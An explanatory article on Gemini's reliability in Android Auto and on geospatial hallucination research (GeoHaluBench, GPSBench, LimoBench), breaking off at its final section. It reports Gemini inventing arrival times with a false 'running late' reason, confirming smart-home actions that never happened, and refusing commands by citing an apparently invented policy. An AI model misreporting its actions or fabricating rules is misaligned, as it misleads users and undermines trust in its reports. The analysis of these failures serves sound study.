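Google said in its August email that Assistant would continue to work after 4 September in cars with Google built-in, which run Google's software without a phone. Gemini is arriving in these cars too. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Gemini's Personal Intelligence buckles up for Android Auto drivers* that Google was bringing a feature for more personal answers to both Android Auto and cars with Google built-in.

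### Fixed commands and chosen tools

A command assistant works from a list of intents, which are the actions its developers have defined for it. Each intent has slots for the information the action needs. "Navigate" has a slot for the destination, and "send message" has one for the recipient and one for the text.

PhoneArena reports a request that a driver made on Android Auto, to text his wife that he was picking up dinner and would be home by six. A command assistant would typically handle it like this:

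1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A classifier scores the text against every intent and picks the best match, here "send message". If no score reaches a set threshold, the assistant says it didn't understand.
3. The assistant fills the slots. The recipient is "wife", and the text is whatever follows.
4. It looks up "wife" in the phone's contacts. If there is no such entry, it asks a scripted question.
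5. A fixed program sends the message, and the assistant plays a stock confirmation.

A language model receives the same text along with a list of tools, each with a description and some fields to fill in, much like slots. The model can output a tool call, an ordinary sentence, a question, or a remark about something else in the request. In the driver's case, Gemini offered to navigate to a restaurant and mentioned that the restaurant took reservations.

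The word "dinner" probably caused this. In the slot design, the assistant passes on the message containing "dinner" without interpreting it, whereas a language model interprets the whole request. A request that mentions picking up dinner resembles many requests for restaurants.

The same freedom makes Gemini useful. In one of Kim's examples, a driver craving barbecue wants a place that is on the route, near the destination and open now. A command assistant could handle this request only if its developers had foreseen the combination and built slots for it. A model can break the request into searches by itself, then answer a follow-up question about whether the ribs are good.

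Command assistants also make mistakes. The classifier may pick the wrong intent, or the contact search may find the wrong person named Chris. But the assistant can only choose from its list, and its spoken replies come from templates. Any number in a reply therefore comes from a record or program, whereas a language model can generate a number without such a source.

Developers can put similar checks around a language model, for example by rejecting a tool call that lacks a required field. Kim's announcement and the help page describe only what changes for drivers, so it isn't clear how many such checks Gemini has on Android Auto, but two errors suggest that there were gaps in them.

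### The car in the Atlantic

In April 2026, a driver in British Columbia, hundreds of miles from the sea, asked Gemini for directions to a Tim Hortons, a Canadian coffee chain. Gemini couldn't provide them. When the driver asked for the car's location, Gemini placed it in the Atlantic Ocean and gave the temperature as 29°C. The driver posted a video on Reddit, and Android Authority's *Gemini on Android Auto hilariously misplaces driver* (2026) reported the incident.

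Android Authority took the answer to mean that the car was off Canada's east coast, and joked that the weather sounded surprisingly temperate. The temperature may be the best clue to what went wrong. 29°C would be normal in the tropical Atlantic, but strange in April in the mountains of British Columbia or off eastern Canada, where the sea is close to freezing that month.

Programs often store a missing number as zero. If both coordinates of a car's position are missing, such a program places the car where the equator crosses the prime meridian, in the Atlantic several hundred kilometres south of Ghana. The error is common enough that programmers have named the spot Null Island. Temperatures there in April are usually in the high twenties Celsius.

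This would explain all three of the driver's observations. The search for the nearest Tim Hortons would have started in the middle of the ocean, thousands of kilometres from any branch and with no road route to one. A weather service would have returned a real temperature for the point it received. Gemini would have correctly described the position as the Atlantic.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Gemini may have made up the location and the temperature, but a model guessing a car's location would be more likely to pick a city than an ocean.

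If the coordinates were zero, this was a data error and not really a hallucination. Conventional software has the same weakness. A rule such as "if there is no position, tell the driver" does not catch the error, because zero is a valid latitude and longitude. A programmer would have to add a rule that rejects that exact point, or any position at sea while the car is driving.

People hope that a language model will notice an impossible location without a special rule. Gemini reported a position in the Atlantic as fact, although it could presumably have explained, if asked, that a car can't be driven there.

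### Seven, fifteen and twelve minutes

The second error is harder to blame on the data. A reader described it in a comment on 9to5Google's *Gemini on Android Auto*, an article from the early months of the rollout. He was leaving home for a 49-minute drive to meet his wife and asked Gemini to send her his estimated time of arrival. Gemini drafted a message saying he would arrive in 7 minutes.

When Gemini gave him the option to change the message, he said "change it". Gemini then wrote another draft, this time with 15 minutes, without prompting him for the new text. He tried once more and got a message saying he was running late and would be there in 12 minutes.

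All three figures are less than a third of the actual travel time. They also differ too much to have come from the routing engine, which would have returned nearly the same time for three requests within a minute. Most likely, Gemini received no travel time and wrote the messages anyway.

A command assistant would use a message template such as "I'll arrive in ___ minutes", with a slot that only the navigation program can fill. If the slot stays empty, the assistant has nothing to send. In a language model's tool call, the whole message may be a single free-text field, which the model can fill with any sentence. After "I will arrive in", the model has to produce something, and people who text that they are on their way mostly write small numbers, so 7, 15 and 12 are plausible continuations and 49 is not.

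Asking for a change probably made things worse. The request indicated that the draft was unsatisfactory but contained no new information about the trip, so the model produced a different plausible number. The third draft also added a reason, that the driver was running late, which nothing in his account supports.

According to the commenter, Assistant had lost the ability to share arrival times years earlier and told him that it couldn't do it. It gave this standard refusal because it had no working command for the job, not out of caution. Still, getting no message would have been better for the driver's wife than getting any of the three.

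The commenter says that Gemini originally sent his arrival time "quite accurately", a feature Kim had advertised. So Gemini probably had a connection to the navigation data that later broke or went unused. An older program would have visibly stopped working at that point, but Gemini began giving invented numbers in the same tone as before.

He caught the error because he knew the drive was long. On a 12-minute drive, he might well have sent a message giving the time as 7 minutes.

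This is one person's account of a version of Gemini that Google has since updated. It still describes the clearest hallucination in the Android Auto reports, because Gemini gave three different answers to the same question, which rules out most other explanations.

### Wrong statements and false confirmations

Most other complaints are about contacts, music, messages and the home, and many don't involve any false information.

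Some do, however. One Reddit user, quoted by Sharma, said that Gemini often fails to make a call or reports that a contact doesn't exist "when it does", and sometimes calls a nearby business with a similar name instead. Reporting an existing contact as missing is a false statement about the phone's address book, whether the model didn't search or the search missed the name. Calling the business is a wrong action, probably caused by the model searching for businesses instead of contacts. A command assistant can also confuse the two, but the user complains that this now happens most of the time.

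False confirmations are potentially more serious, since they give the user no reason to check. In early September 2026, dozens of people with watches running Google's Wear OS reported that Gemini could no longer control their smart-home devices. According to *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026), Gemini told them it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened. The same commands worked from phones and smart speakers.

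The watch bug is relevant to cars because in both cases Gemini writes the reply while a separate program carries out the action. Gemini should say "I've turned off the lights" only after the program that controls the lights reports success. If no such report arrived, Gemini hallucinated the confirmation. If the program wrongly reported success, Gemini repeated a false report. The users' reports don't show which happened, and Google later said it had fixed the bug. Tech Brew's reviewer had a similar experience in navigation, when Gemini confirmed a new route that still led to the old jewellery shop.

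Soon afterwards, drivers reported a related problem on Android Auto, where Gemini refused commands that had worked for months, such as turning on the air conditioning at home. Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, quotes Gemini's explanation that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". The driver at least knew that the command had failed.

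The refusal may itself have contained a false statement. It is worded like a rule, and Google may have introduced one, but Horne found no confirmation of this. One user found that the commands still worked in the Gemini app. Requests in the car may have been going to Gemini in the Maps app, which has different tools, and the model may have lacked the right tool and given a made-up policy as the reason.

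### Lost functions and outages

Some commands that Google promised would still work have failed for users. Users told 9to5Google that they couldn't make calls, control Waze by voice or start their Google Home routines, which are sequences of actions triggered by a single phrase. Another user used to ask Assistant for directions to a friend's house by giving the friend's name, and Assistant opened Google Maps with the saved address. Gemini fails to recognize the contact much more often.

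In *Android Auto's Gemini Switch Leaves Drivers Frustrated*, Hawkins (2026) reports similar trouble with places he often visits, because Gemini responded with question after question about which one he meant. He also mentions a driver who asked for songs on Spotify and got a reply that Gemini couldn't help with playing videos on the road. The request seems to have triggered a safety rule meant for something else.

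Simons adds that Assistant could carry out some commands offline, while the Gemini app can't carry out any. Drivers outside mobile coverage therefore lose those commands, however good the model is.

The remedy for these lost functions, which are not hallucinations, is ordinary engineering, such as building the missing tools and testing old commands before each release. A commenter in Sharma's article asked why Google had not done this before making Gemini the default.

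Functions that Gemini does have can also stop working temporarily. Over a weekend in June 2026, calls through Gemini began to fail with the message "Something went wrong. Please try again". *Gemini call bug on Android Auto leaves drivers staring at error messages* (McNeal, 2026) reported the problem on Monday, 15 June, a week after a partial outage of Gemini as a whole. Clearing the app's data and reinstalling it did not help. The next day Google confirmed the fault and released an app update that fixed it, according to *Google issues quick fix for broken Android Auto phone calls* (McNeal, 2026).

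The error message was accurate, so it misled nobody, and Google fixed the fault quickly. Before the fix, some drivers got their calls working again by switching back to Assistant. That option was gone by November, when Gemini kept asking some owners of Galaxy and Pixel phones "Who do you want to call?" Matei (2026), in *Android Auto gets stuck in a loop*, notes that the problem followed a wider rollout of Gemini but leaves open whether the rollout caused it.

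### Assistant before the switch

By late 2025 Google Assistant often didn't work, although many of the complaints about Gemini compare it with an Assistant that did. TechRadar's *Android Auto users complain about broken Google Assistant* collects reports from drivers who were still waiting for Gemini. Assistant failed to understand spoken destinations, didn't respond to requests for Spotify and couldn't find nearby petrol stations. One driver had gone back to the car's built-in navigation. Some of these features still worked in the Google Maps app outside Android Auto, so the map data were probably not at fault.

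The reason Assistant got worse isn't known. Google may have put less work into software it was about to retire, or changes made for Gemini may have broken parts of it. Either way, Gemini may be less reliable than Assistant was in its best years and still be better than what some drivers had in the autumn of 2025.

This helps explain the favourable reports. A user in Germany called Gemini on Android Auto a "total game-changer" for its grasp of natural language, and others were glad to be rid of Assistant's "I didn't understand". A 9to5Google writer was a big fan and thought the car was perhaps the best place to use Gemini so far, although he found it long-winded. *Make long drives easier with this Android Auto feature* (Vătu, 2026) recommends Gemini because it can do much more than Assistant. Even critics at Android Authority acknowledged that some users found it better for tasks such as suggesting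 places along a route.

People who praise Gemini mostly mention open-ended questions, and people who complain mostly mention short commands, so both can be right. The commenter with the 49-minute drive loved Gemini at first.

### The reader poll

Android Authority asked its readers about their experience with Gemini on Android Auto. The poll had 13 votes when it appeared in a spring article, and 598 in Horne's article of 18 September. The published percentages total 101 because of rounding. The last column excludes people who had not tried Gemini and divides each remaining percentage by 81, the sum of the percentages for the other five answers.

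| Answer | All voters | Voters who had tried it |
|---|---|---|
| "I love it. It's smarter than Google Assistant." | 5% | 6% |
| "Mostly good, but still needs polish." | 12% | 15% |
| "Mixed. It's helpful sometimes, frustrating often." | 17% | 21% |
| "Too chatty and unreliable." | 29% | 36% |
| "I already switched back to Google Assistant." | 18% | 22% |
| "I haven't tried Gemini on Android Auto yet." | 20% | – |

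Among people who had tried Gemini, 58% chose one of the two clearly negative answers and 21% chose one of the two positive ones. More than a fifth had gone back to Assistant, an option Google was removing when Horne's article came out.

The voters selected themselves by reading a website for Android enthusiasts, opening an article about Gemini's faults and voting. Drivers whose commands work have little reason to do any of that. The 58% would have a margin of error of about four and a half percentage points only if the voters were a random sample of drivers.

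The effect can be very large. Suppose 20% of drivers who have tried Gemini are unhappy with it, and each of them is 5.5 times as likely to vote as any other driver. For every 100 drivers, the unhappy ones then have a weight of 20 × 5.5 = 110, against 80 for everyone else. The poll would show 110/190, or 58%, unhappy, which matches the actual result. More votes would not correct this, because unhappy drivers would still be more likely to vote.

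The poll has smaller problems too. The votes may have come in over several months, during which Google changed Gemini repeatedly. The answers also overlap, since someone who went back to Assistant because Gemini was too chatty fit two answers but could pick only one. And "chatty and unreliable" combines a complaint about style with one about accuracy, so the poll can't show how many people got wrong information.

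The Reddit threads have the same bias, and they don't show what share of drivers had problems. Dozens of people reported the June call failure, but nobody outside Google knows how many drivers tried to make a call that weekend. Several of the articles also draw on the same few forums, so they are not independent evidence of how common the problems are.

### Talking while driving

The most common complaint about Gemini's manner is that it talks too much. One driver asked for music and got a long lecture that he couldn't interrupt. He asked again and still got no music. Others had forgotten their question by the time Gemini finished answering. Hawkins and 9to5Google's writer both noticed that it keeps talking about places after the driver has picked one on the screen. Gemini has no setting for shorter answers, but users say that asking it to be concise helps.

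PhoneArena found drivers who said that Gemini made them angry at the wheel, who expected it to cause accidents, or who had given up on voice control. According to PhoneArena, Google's position is that natural conversation distracts drivers less. This is plausible for a complicated request, which might otherwise take several commands or a look at the screen. It is much less plausible for "Navigate home", because any conversation is longer than the single command it replaced.

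PhoneArena offers no measurements for either side. A proper test would give the same drivers the same tasks with both assistants and record how long each task took, how often they looked away from the road and whether they noticed wrong answers. It would also have to analyze short commands and open-ended questions separately, because an average over both could hide worse results on one. Google has made this test harder to run by removing Assistant from most of the phones drivers would use in it.

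## GeoHaluBench: a test of the places language models invent

When a driver asked Gemini to text his arrival time, it gave 7, 15 and then 12 minutes for a 49-minute drive. A language model without a map invents addresses in much the same way, and two studies help explain why. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to work out which kinds of fact a model will get wrong. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on GeoHaluBench, a set of questions about places in real cities that the models had to answer using only what they had learned in training.

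### Facts without a pattern

A language model learns to predict likely text, which works well where text follows patterns. A model can learn from enough American addresses that the house number comes before the street, that many towns have a Main Street and that postcodes starting with 97 belong to Oregon. But no pattern connects a pharmacy's name to its house number, so that address has to appear in the model's training data, preferably more than once.

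Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts, and their main example is birthdays. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also estimate how common such errors should be. Suppose the training text mentions pharmacy addresses ten times. One pharmacy appears four times, another three times, and three others once each. Three of the ten mentions are one-offs, so the "singleton rate" is 30%. Many one-offs suggest that the text has missed many pharmacies, and by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention someone comes across is of a missing pharmacy is also roughly 30%.

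A model can only guess at birthdays missing from its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its first stage of training. Their theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that minimum, where N is the number of mentions, so ten mentions are far too few for the theorem to give a useful minimum. At 100 million mentions, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points.

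The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text includes wrong addresses and shops that have closed, so real models should do worse.

They also show that a model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it errs in sorting an even mix of true and false ones. If a model can't tell 214 Main Street from 216, it will be wrong on half of such a mix. Twice that is 100%, so it will nearly always give a wrong number when it has to supply one.

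Hallucination is still avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else, and a conventional geocoder is close to such a program.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the pharmacy's house number. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing then scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as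 right or wrong.

To fix this, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of a guess is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). "I don't know" still scores 0, so a guess has a higher expected score only when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
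|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. Out of every 100, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined to answer 1, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

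This comparison also shows that developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI trained a model to decline half the questions even though that doesn't help its accuracy. Nor can we tell from the argument how many of a particular app's errors come from the incentive. But the argument does apply to models that can search, because when a search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in Nature, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

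### Turning a map into questions

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released GeoHaluBench in July 2025. They first built SpatialKG, a knowledge graph (a database of things and the links between them). They took the data from OpenStreetMap and Foursquare's open list of places, and used a program to filter out poor entries.

The graph has three kinds of entity: points of interest such as cafés, areas such as industrial districts, and roads. Five kinds of relation connect them. A point can lie in an area or near another point, an area can be near another area or connect to a road, and two roads can intersect. Entities also have attributes, namely the address and category of a point, the size and land use of an area, and the length of a road.

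The researchers sort errors by the part of the graph that the model gets wrong:

- In an entity error, the model accepts a place that doesn't exist or denies one that does. One question asks which of three options is a point of interest in Beijing: "Silver Spoon Cafe", "Haidian Library" or "None of the other options". The library is real and the café is made up. Choosing the café counts as fabrication, and choosing "None" counts as omission.
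- In a relation error, the model gets a link wrong, for example by stating that two parallel streets intersect. It can also deny a link that exists.
- In an attribute error, the model gets a detail of a real place wrong, for example by calling a branch of Ajisen Ramen a fast-food restaurant when the graph lists it as a noodle restaurant.

Two of the errors in Ask Maps would fit this scheme. Placing Elliott Bay Books "one block east" was a relation error, and giving Jerry's Tavern a pizza menu was an attribute error. The error about Cicoria, the pizzeria that had closed, would fit less easily, because the graph doesn't record opening hours or whether a place is still in business.

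Each city has 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers can tell the type of error from the option a model picks. To get plausible fake names, they asked a large Llama model from Meta to invent some and removed any that matched a real entry in the graph. This check can't catch real places that are missing from the graph. If Beijing has a Silver Spoon Cafe that neither source lists, a model that picks it will be marked wrong even though its answer is correct.

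### Scores close to chance

The 19 models came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them. These are some of the results for Beijing, as percentages of correct answers. "Overall" is the average of the three types.

| Model | Entity | Relation | Attribute | Overall |
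|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.7 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.0 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 36.8 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 41.3 |
| Random guessing | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.8 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 26.9 |

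Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, with half its answers right, but random guessing would have got more than a third right. If a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, the share it answers without guessing is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), or about 23% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 13% for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because the models didn't pick at random.

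Alibaba's smallest Qwen model beat a Llama model about 800 times its size. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that small models have potential on this task. A simpler explanation is that both models scored near chance, where a bias toward certain options can affect the score more than knowledge does.

The researchers found more omissions relative to fabrications than they expected, and concluded that the models mostly lacked knowledge rather than inventing things. This is less reassuring for an app, because the test gives the model a "None" option and a user asking for the nearest pharmacy does not. Kalai and colleagues' argument also implies that producing a true address is harder than recognizing one.

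The most direct evidence on addresses comes from a version of the test that added the option "Cannot Determine". Only two of the 19 models beat random guessing, which scored 24%, at picking a Beijing place's address. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o both scored 16%. Yet 18 of the 19 scored at least 60% when asked what category a place belonged to. The name "Ajisen Ramen", for example, makes the category almost obvious but gives no clue to the address. There seem to have been only 50 address questions, so the individual scores are imprecise, but the gap between the two tasks is very large.

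Some of the low address scores may reflect caution, because "Cannot Determine" earned no points. Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of scoring, and as they predict, it moved models that rarely declined to answer up the ranking. By task score, the smallest Qwen model came first with 42%, while the version with 72 billion parameters fell from 45% to 21%. Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern and concluded that training should neither forbid nor force abstention.

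### Dynamic factuality aligning

Wang and colleagues also tried to train the errors away. Their method, which they call dynamic factuality aligning or DynamicKTO, adapts an existing technique named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It works like this:

1. A program turns entries in the graph into questions with true and false answers, each with a label. For Ajisen Ramen, "noodle restaurant" gets the label "factual" and "fast food restaurant" gets "hallucinated".
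2. For each answer, the program compares the probability that the model in training assigns to it with the probability that the original model assigned. The logarithm of this ratio, r, measures how far training has shifted the answer.
3. For a true answer, it computes σ(β(r − z)), where z is a measure of the model's overall drift from the original and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. For a false answer, it reverses the sign inside the brackets.
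4. It adjusts the model's weights to raise this value, which makes true answers more probable and false ones less.
5. It sets β according to the type of question: 0.1 for entities, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes. Ordinary KTO uses one β throughout.

With a smaller β, training continues to reward further change for much longer. If z is zero, the value for a true answer reaches 0.9 when training has made the answer 9^(1/β) times as probable as it was. That is 81 times with β at 0.5, after which there is little left to gain, and about 3.5 billion times with β at 0.1. The researchers chose the smallest β for entities because the original model was worst at distinguishing true from false there.

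On the version with "Cannot Determine", training raised the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 35.1% to 48.6%, while the best run of ordinary KTO reached 37.5%. The paper's headline gain of 29.6% is the relative improvement over that run, a difference of 11 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues trained the model separately on each type of question with the same values of β, it reached only 42.3%.

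The trained model still got more than half the questions wrong. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 63.8%, so the training seems to have made it less accurate on other subjects. A small Qwen model improved less on GeoHaluBench, from 18.1% to 24.3%.

It is also unclear whether the trained model learned more about Beijing or learned to spot the kind of name that Llama makes up, because the same large Llama model wrote the fake names for both the training examples and the test. No question appeared word for word in both sets, but that doesn't show which of the two the model learned.

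Even a perfect version would be an awkward way to maintain a map, because the model would need more training each time a pharmacy moved, and that training might erase something else it had learned.

### Newer models, same weakness

Newer models have done better at geometry than at recalling places. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026) tested 14 models without tools, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% at calculating distances between pairs of coordinates. But when asked to name the city at given coordinates, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 23% of the time, although it got the country right 97% of the time. The worst model named the right city 1% of the time.

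The marking was strict. One sample question gives a point in Canidelo, part of Vila Nova de Gaia in Portugal, and a model that answered Porto, across the river, would have got no credit. This strictness makes the 23% look worse than it is, though directions starting from Porto would still be wrong for a driver in Canidelo.

Truong and colleagues then checked whether models had memorized a table of coordinates by giving them a city's name and latitude and asking for its longitude. On average, the models got within a tenth of a degree, or up to about 11 kilometres, only 8.3% of the time. Moving the coordinates in the city questions by up to about a kilometre made almost no difference to the scores. Both results suggest that the models have no memorized list of places, only approximate knowledge of where places are, which is good enough for choosing a country but not a street.

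Models from late 2026 still have the problem. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without map tools on one small Indiana city, and they scored between 0.5% and 12.0%. LimoBench required exact answers, whereas models could score a third on GeoHaluBench by guessing among the options, so these scores don't mean that models got worse.

### Better in New York

If a model's memory of a place depends on how often the place appears in text, models should do better in famous places. Wang and colleagues ran GeoHaluBench in six cities, and their data only partly support their conclusion that models hallucinate more in less represented cities. The table gives average scores, as percentages, for the seven models they reported for every city.

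| City | All questions | Relation questions only |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2 | 41.4 |
| Sucre, Bolivia | 42.3 | 35.1 |
| Beijing | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| Kabul | 40.5 | 34.0 |
| Cairo | 40.3 | 35.0 |
| London | 39.6 | 36.8 |

All seven models did better in New York than in Beijing or London. But London came last overall, behind Kabul, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more text about a city means fewer errors. This may be partly because each city had its own fake names, so the questions weren't equally hard. Results on the relation questions were closer to what one would expect, with Sucre, Kabul and Cairo all scoring below the three richer cities.

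GPSBench has stronger evidence because it covers more than 18,000 locations. Models named the right city from its coordinates 14.7% of the time in North America and 11.0% in western Europe, but only 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Their accuracy at calculating distances varied much less between regions, so the gap is mainly in recall of places. Models also sometimes substituted a better-known place with the same name. One answer about Rye, in Australia, was wrong because the model used the English town instead.

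The unevenness appears within countries too. Choudhary and colleagues asked two recent models to convert places in four American cities to coordinates and back. Errors were generally larger in Indianapolis and West Lafayette, Indiana, than in Chicago and New York. They asked only ten questions of each kind per city, but the result fits the other results. A company that tests its assistant mainly in big American cities will overestimate how well it works elsewhere, at least when the assistant answers from memory.

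### Would a user notice?

In *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (September 2026), Subramanian and Jain reviewed the literature on language models in geographic information systems, the software that planners and emergency services use to analyse maps. They claim that non-experts find false spatial statements harder to catch than other false statements because, unlike an obviously wrong date or name, a confident description of a route has no visible sign of being wrong.

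This is plausible, but they cite no test with users. Their example of a system sending flood responders down roads that don't exist is hypothetical. They do cite an experiment in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, described a wrong walking route in every one of about 25 trials. That shows that models make such errors, but it doesn't show whether people miss them. Choudhary and colleagues also remark that users may have trouble telling plausible coordinates from correct ones, but didn't test this either.

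The comparison isn't quite fair. An obviously wrong location is also easy to notice. The driver in British Columbia noticed when Gemini put his car in the Atlantic. The three dates DeepSeek gave for Kalai's birthday look as plausible as a wrong house number. With a map on the screen, a location may even be easier to check than a birthday.

People mostly ask for directions when they don't know the way, so a weaker version of the claim, that they are badly placed to notice a mistake, seems right. Droid Life's reviewer could spot errors because they already knew Portland's pizza places, and the driver with the 49-minute journey knew how long it took. An experiment could settle the stronger claim by showing people equally plausible true and false statements about places and other subjects, and counting how many false ones they catch for each.

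Subramanian and Jain also report that methods for checking a generated statement against the map data it describes are "largely absent" from the work they reviewed. They covered literature up to January 2026 and did not aim to be exhaustive. Their review doesn't discuss GeoHaluBench, which compares models' answers with map data. Their claim still holds for checking generated text, because GeoHaluBench only marks prepared options and could not find a false sentence in a paragraph from Ask Maps.

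Once such a checker had extracted a claim like "Elliott Bay Books is one block east", it could easily compare the direction with the map and reject the sentence if the direction is wrong. Extracting the claim would be harder, because the program would have to work out which shop the sentence refers to and where the user is starting from. A phrase like "a short walk" also has no exact value to check. Companies may already run checks of this kind without publishing them.

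## LimoBench: the same questions with and without a map database

If language models guess when they have to recall an address, the obvious remedy is to let them look it up. In November 2026, Choudhary and colleagues published an experiment that measured how much this helps. They asked the same models the same questions about one small city, first with no tools and then with a set of map tools called Limo. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored 3.1% without the tools and 99.3% with them.

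No other result in this field shows nearly as large a gain. The gain's relevance to navigation apps depends on the questions asked and the source of the correct answers.

### Seven operations in West Lafayette

The researchers loaded an OpenStreetMap extract for West Lafayette, Indiana, with 494 points of interest, into a database and generated 82 questions from it. Seventy are plainly worded, ten for each of seven operations.

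| Operation | What the model has to find | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | The coordinates of a place or address | Within 50 metres |
| Reverse geocoding | The place or address at given coordinates | The right place or address |
| Routing | The length of a route by car, by bicycle or on foot | Within 1%, or within one metre |
| Directionality | The direction from one place to another | The right one of eight compass points |
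| Range search | All places of a kind within a distance or area | Partial credit |
| Nearest-neighbour search | The nearest few places of a kind | Partial credit |
| Spatial join | Places from two groups that lie close together | Partial credit |

The partial credit is an F1 score, which is twice the number of correct places in the model's answer, divided by the number of places in that answer plus the number in the right answer. If the right answer is five supermarkets and the model's answer consists of three of them, the score is 2 × 3/(3 + 5), or 0.75.

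LimoBench scores a missing answer as zero, the same as a wrong one, so a model that scores 3% may have declined to answer some questions rather than made up answers to all the rest. It marks routing questions on distance alone, so it doesn't test travel times, which Gemini got wrong for the driver with the 49-minute journey.

The other 12 questions use nicknames and loose phrases. To answer "How far is the walk from PMU to the Co-Rec?", the model must work out that PMU is Purdue's student union and the Co-Rec is its sports centre. The researchers kept a loose phrase only if every sensible reading led to the same answer. For example, they could ask for a cinema within "a short bike ride" of the vet school because the second-nearest cinema is much farther away than the nearest.

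They ran each configuration three times. The scores below are for the 70 plain questions unless stated otherwise.

### What the models knew on their own

Compass directions account for 2.9 of GPT-6 Luna's 3.1 percentage points. They make up a seventh of the questions, and the model got 20% of them right. On the other six operations, it scored about 0.3%. Picking one of eight compass points at random would be right 12.5% of the time, and would get at least two out of ten right in more than a third of attempts. So there is little sign that the model knew anything precise about West Lafayette.

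Larger models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12.0%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 11.5%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 9.4% overall and 40% on compass directions. No model exceeded 13.3% on geocoding or routing.

Giving the model more time to reason didn't help much. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the average time per question rose from about 6 to 28 seconds and the cost nearly quadrupled. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, left the score between 3.1% and 3.9%. These results are to be expected if the problem is missing facts, because a model can't work out a house number by reasoning.

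The questions cover one small city, and the researchers caution that their results don't establish how models would do elsewhere. If a model remembers more about a famous city, it has less to gain from the tools there.

### What the tools added, and what they cost

With Limo, GPT-6 Luna got every question right on geocoding, reverse geocoding, routing and directions. It scored 99.3% on range searches, 98.9% on nearest neighbours and 97.2% on spatial joins.

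With the tools, the choice of model mattered much less. Scores ran from 92.2% to 100% in the comparison of models from different companies. But GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 0% to only 73.6%, and it averaged more than one failed tool call for every two questions. A MiniMax model had a slightly higher failure rate but still reached 99.7% by trying again.

Reasoning effort and temperature again made little difference, this time because scores were already close to 100%. GPT-6 Luna scored 99.7% at both medium and high effort.

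The costs were modest:

| GPT-6 Luna, per question | Alone | With Limo |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 6.18 seconds | 6.36 seconds |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | about 2,500 | 19,200 |
| Cost | $0.00019 | $0.00042 |

Token use rises so steeply because the model processes the tool descriptions and all the tool results at every step. Most of these tokens are input, which is cheaper than output, so the cost only roughly doubles, from $19 to $42 per 100,000 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered every question correctly but cost about 11 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

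The added time of a fifth of a second is probably too low for a real app. The map services ran on the researchers' own computer and held a single small city, whereas an app has to search a map of the world over a network, although conventional map services are fast too.

### Five supermarkets near a school

Consider a question asking for the five supermarkets nearest to a particular school. Going by the paper's description of the tools, the model and the map software would share the work roughly like this:

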